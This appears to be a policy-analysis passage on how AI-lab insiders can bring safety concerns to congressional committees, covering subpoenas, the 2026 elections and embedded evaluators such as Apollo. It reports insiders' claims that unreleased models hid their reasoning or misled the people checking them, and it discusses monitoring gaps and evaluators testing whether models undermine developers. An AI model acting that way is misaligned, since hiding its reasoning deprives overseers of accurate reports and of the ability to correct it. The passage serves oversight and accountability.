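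Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was a current employee speaking under his own name, but he gave a judgement about the future and did not reveal a secret incident.

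Members of Congress responded within a day to an Anthropic researcher's posts warning that AI could cause extinction. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, called the posts "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu called them "exhibit number 739" in favour of his bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

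Cruz also said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing the three together and describes Cruz as already co-sponsoring the bill. But according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon therefore cannot have started the bill, though he may have made it more urgent.

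Coxon attracted far more attention than the engineer could expect, but he gave legislators little they could check. He testified by name in New York the following month, and he can now criticise both companies without fear of losing a job at either. The engineer can report only one fact, that a monitor was off, but a committee could demand the records that would confirm it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies spoke to Axios in confidence in November. They said some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations for the people checking them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even to its own disadvantage.

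Several senators called for immediate action the next day. Mark Kelly, for example, wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees" (International Business Times, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). People who wouldn't let Axios publish their names are unlikely to agree to testify on camera, so a private interview with committee staff would be a more realistic offer.

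### Which results depended on an insider

Legislators often mention whistleblowers when they announce an inquiry, even when most of their facts came from the company. The table gives a rough judgement of how much insiders mattered in each case.

| What happened | Main source of the facts | Would it have happened without an insider? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and state lawsuits about Instagram | Haugen's documents | Probably not |
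| Senate hearing on Meta's virtual reality research | Documents from four employees | No |
| Senators' questions about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 | Unnamed insiders, a complaint to the SEC and the press | Probably not |
| Protection for reports of security weaknesses in S. 1792 | Possibly Saunders | Unclear |
| Casar's letters of August and September 2026 | Company disclosures, press reports and outside testers | Probably |
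| The October questions about ignored warnings | Two OpenAI employees, through The New York Times | No |
| The catastrophic-risk bill by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Work that began before Coxon resigned | Yes |
| Senators' calls for action in November 2026 | Unnamed insiders, through Axios | Probably not |

In most of the cases where insiders mattered, their information also reached the press. Press coverage may be better than confidential reports at making legislators act. But the table can include only public cases, and most cases become public through the press.

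A successful confidential report might leave no sign that it existed. Suppose the engineer tells a committee about the monitoring gap, staff send her employer a letter asking a specific question, and the company quietly changes its procedures. The letter seems routine, she keeps her job, and nobody counts the case as a success. Failed reports are just as hard to count, since an office that ignores a message rarely says so. We therefore can't tell from the public cases how often confidential reporting works.

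### Letters, committee requests and subpoenas

A company can ignore Casar's letters because no law requires it to answer a member of Congress. Its main reasons to reply are publicity and the chance that the member will later have more power. It can also answer selectively. After its August reply, OpenAI could say it had cooperated, and the lawmakers could not check its files for what was missing.

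In another letter of 10 August, Democrats tried to get around this by asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). But Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled the schedule, and The Next Web notes that members of the minority cannot call hearings or issue subpoenas themselves.

Requests from committee leaders are harder to refuse. On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). The company could still refuse, but it would risk both parties voting for a subpoena.

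Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. The breach was already public, so the inquiry did not depend on a confidential source. Hawley chairs a Judiciary subcommittee and is in the majority until January, so he has a better chance of obtaining a subpoena than Casar does. He does not appear to have announced a subpoena or any findings by the end of November.

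In August 2025 Reuters published details of a leaked internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so the leak and the reporting led to the change before Hawley acted.

A committee with broad powers may also choose a subject other than monitoring. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May for a briefing and documents about conflicts of interest among the company's directors and officers. The committee noted in its letter that House rules let it investigate "any matter" at "any time", so it could have asked about monitoring too.

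#### Enforcing a subpoena

Even a subpoena can take a long time to produce documents. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, head of the classified advertising website Backpage, for documents about how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Ferrer refused to hand over most of them. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee published its report in January 2017.

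The Senate could sue Ferrer because a federal law lets it enforce subpoenas against private people in court. The House has no such law and usually votes to authorise each lawsuit. Either chamber can also vote to refer someone for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. The House referred both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. Prosecutors won a conviction against Bannon for ignoring a House subpoena but declined to charge Meadows.

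The engineer's list of which records exist could shorten the process, because a company's lawyers can negotiate for months over a demand for "all documents about monitoring".

### What the 2026 elections may change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and control their subpoenas. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, which could then demand the logs that OpenAI did not give him.

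AI safety is less certain to come first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have said they will investigate, and many of its late-November entries concern the chip company Nvidia and its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is also on the Democrats' agenda. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it might take subjects away from their own committees. Without one, an insider might have to guess which of several committees will handle her information.

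The elections also change which staff can help someone who has already reported. If the engineer confided in Democratic committee staff in October, those staff may be able to use subpoenas in January. If she told the Republican chair's staff, they will lose subpoena power but still know her name, and she may want to ask what they plan to do with their notes. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new committee would have to reissue any still outstanding.

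New laws will remain difficult to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Democrats could investigate a company without Republican votes, but they would need Republican votes to pass a law protecting the employees who told them about it.

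### Partisanship and delay

The argument against taking safety information to legislators is that they may use it mainly to attack opponents or attract attention. Only Democrats signed Casar's August letter to OpenAI, and his office published it the day he sent it. Mills links Democrats' growing interest in AI to the 2028 presidential election. If an insider's report fits one party's campaign, members of the other party could dismiss it without reading it.

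But AI safety divides the parties less neatly than the tax investigations did. A Democrat and a Republican led the 2021 inquiry into Facebook. In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to The Korea Times. The shutdown bill that Lieu promoted after Coxon resigned also has a Republican sponsor. An insider can reduce the risk of partisanship by choosing staff who work with the other party, though more people may then learn her name.

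Inaction is a more serious problem. One recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills, none of which became law, according to The News International. In 2024, Saunders warned about poor internal security. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law on AI developers' security or protected the employees who report on it. The engineer could take a considerable personal risk, and the only result might be an unanswered letter to her employer.

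The engineer still has a good reason to tell Congress, because a committee can demand the original records even if the company objects, and can publish them. That power is much more useful to her if a committee is already interested in training and monitoring. If the only interested member cannot issue a subpoena, the engineer may reasonably decide to wait.

### Embedded evaluators

Independent evaluators working inside an AI company could find some of the same facts without a whistleblower. Altman promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement came three days after Casar's deadline. However, OpenAI said it was keeping commitments made under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement it had signed with other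 companies in September, so Casar's letter may have had little to do with the announcement.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for Apollo in detail. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it if they tried. OpenAI will give them access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. It may ask them to remove confidential information from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

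That is much better access than outsiders had to the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's team had six days on site for that investigation and so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The magazine argues that the new arrangements still fall well short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff it talks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics have made similar complaints. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such programmes, which it expects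 to deepen.

The terms make Apollo's team a poor choice for a confidential report. Head Topics reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants to keep a concern from her managers would therefore be safer going to a congressional office. After the October dismissals over contact with an outside researcher, she might not want to approach an assessor.

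Assessors are much more useful when they can find problems themselves. If an assessor with full access to training records noticed that a run had no alerts for 31 hours, no employee would have to decide whether to risk her job by reporting it, and the employer would have no reason to suspect twelve people. The assessor could also judge how dangerous the gap was, which congressional staff would struggle to do.

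But an assessor who sees only selected records could miss the run, and a voluntary programme can end when the agreement does. Congress could require audits and guarantee auditors the right to see complete records and speak privately with staff. Until then, a committee could ask OpenAI's assessors whether they had seen the monitoring records for every training run, and compare their answer with what an insider had told the committee.
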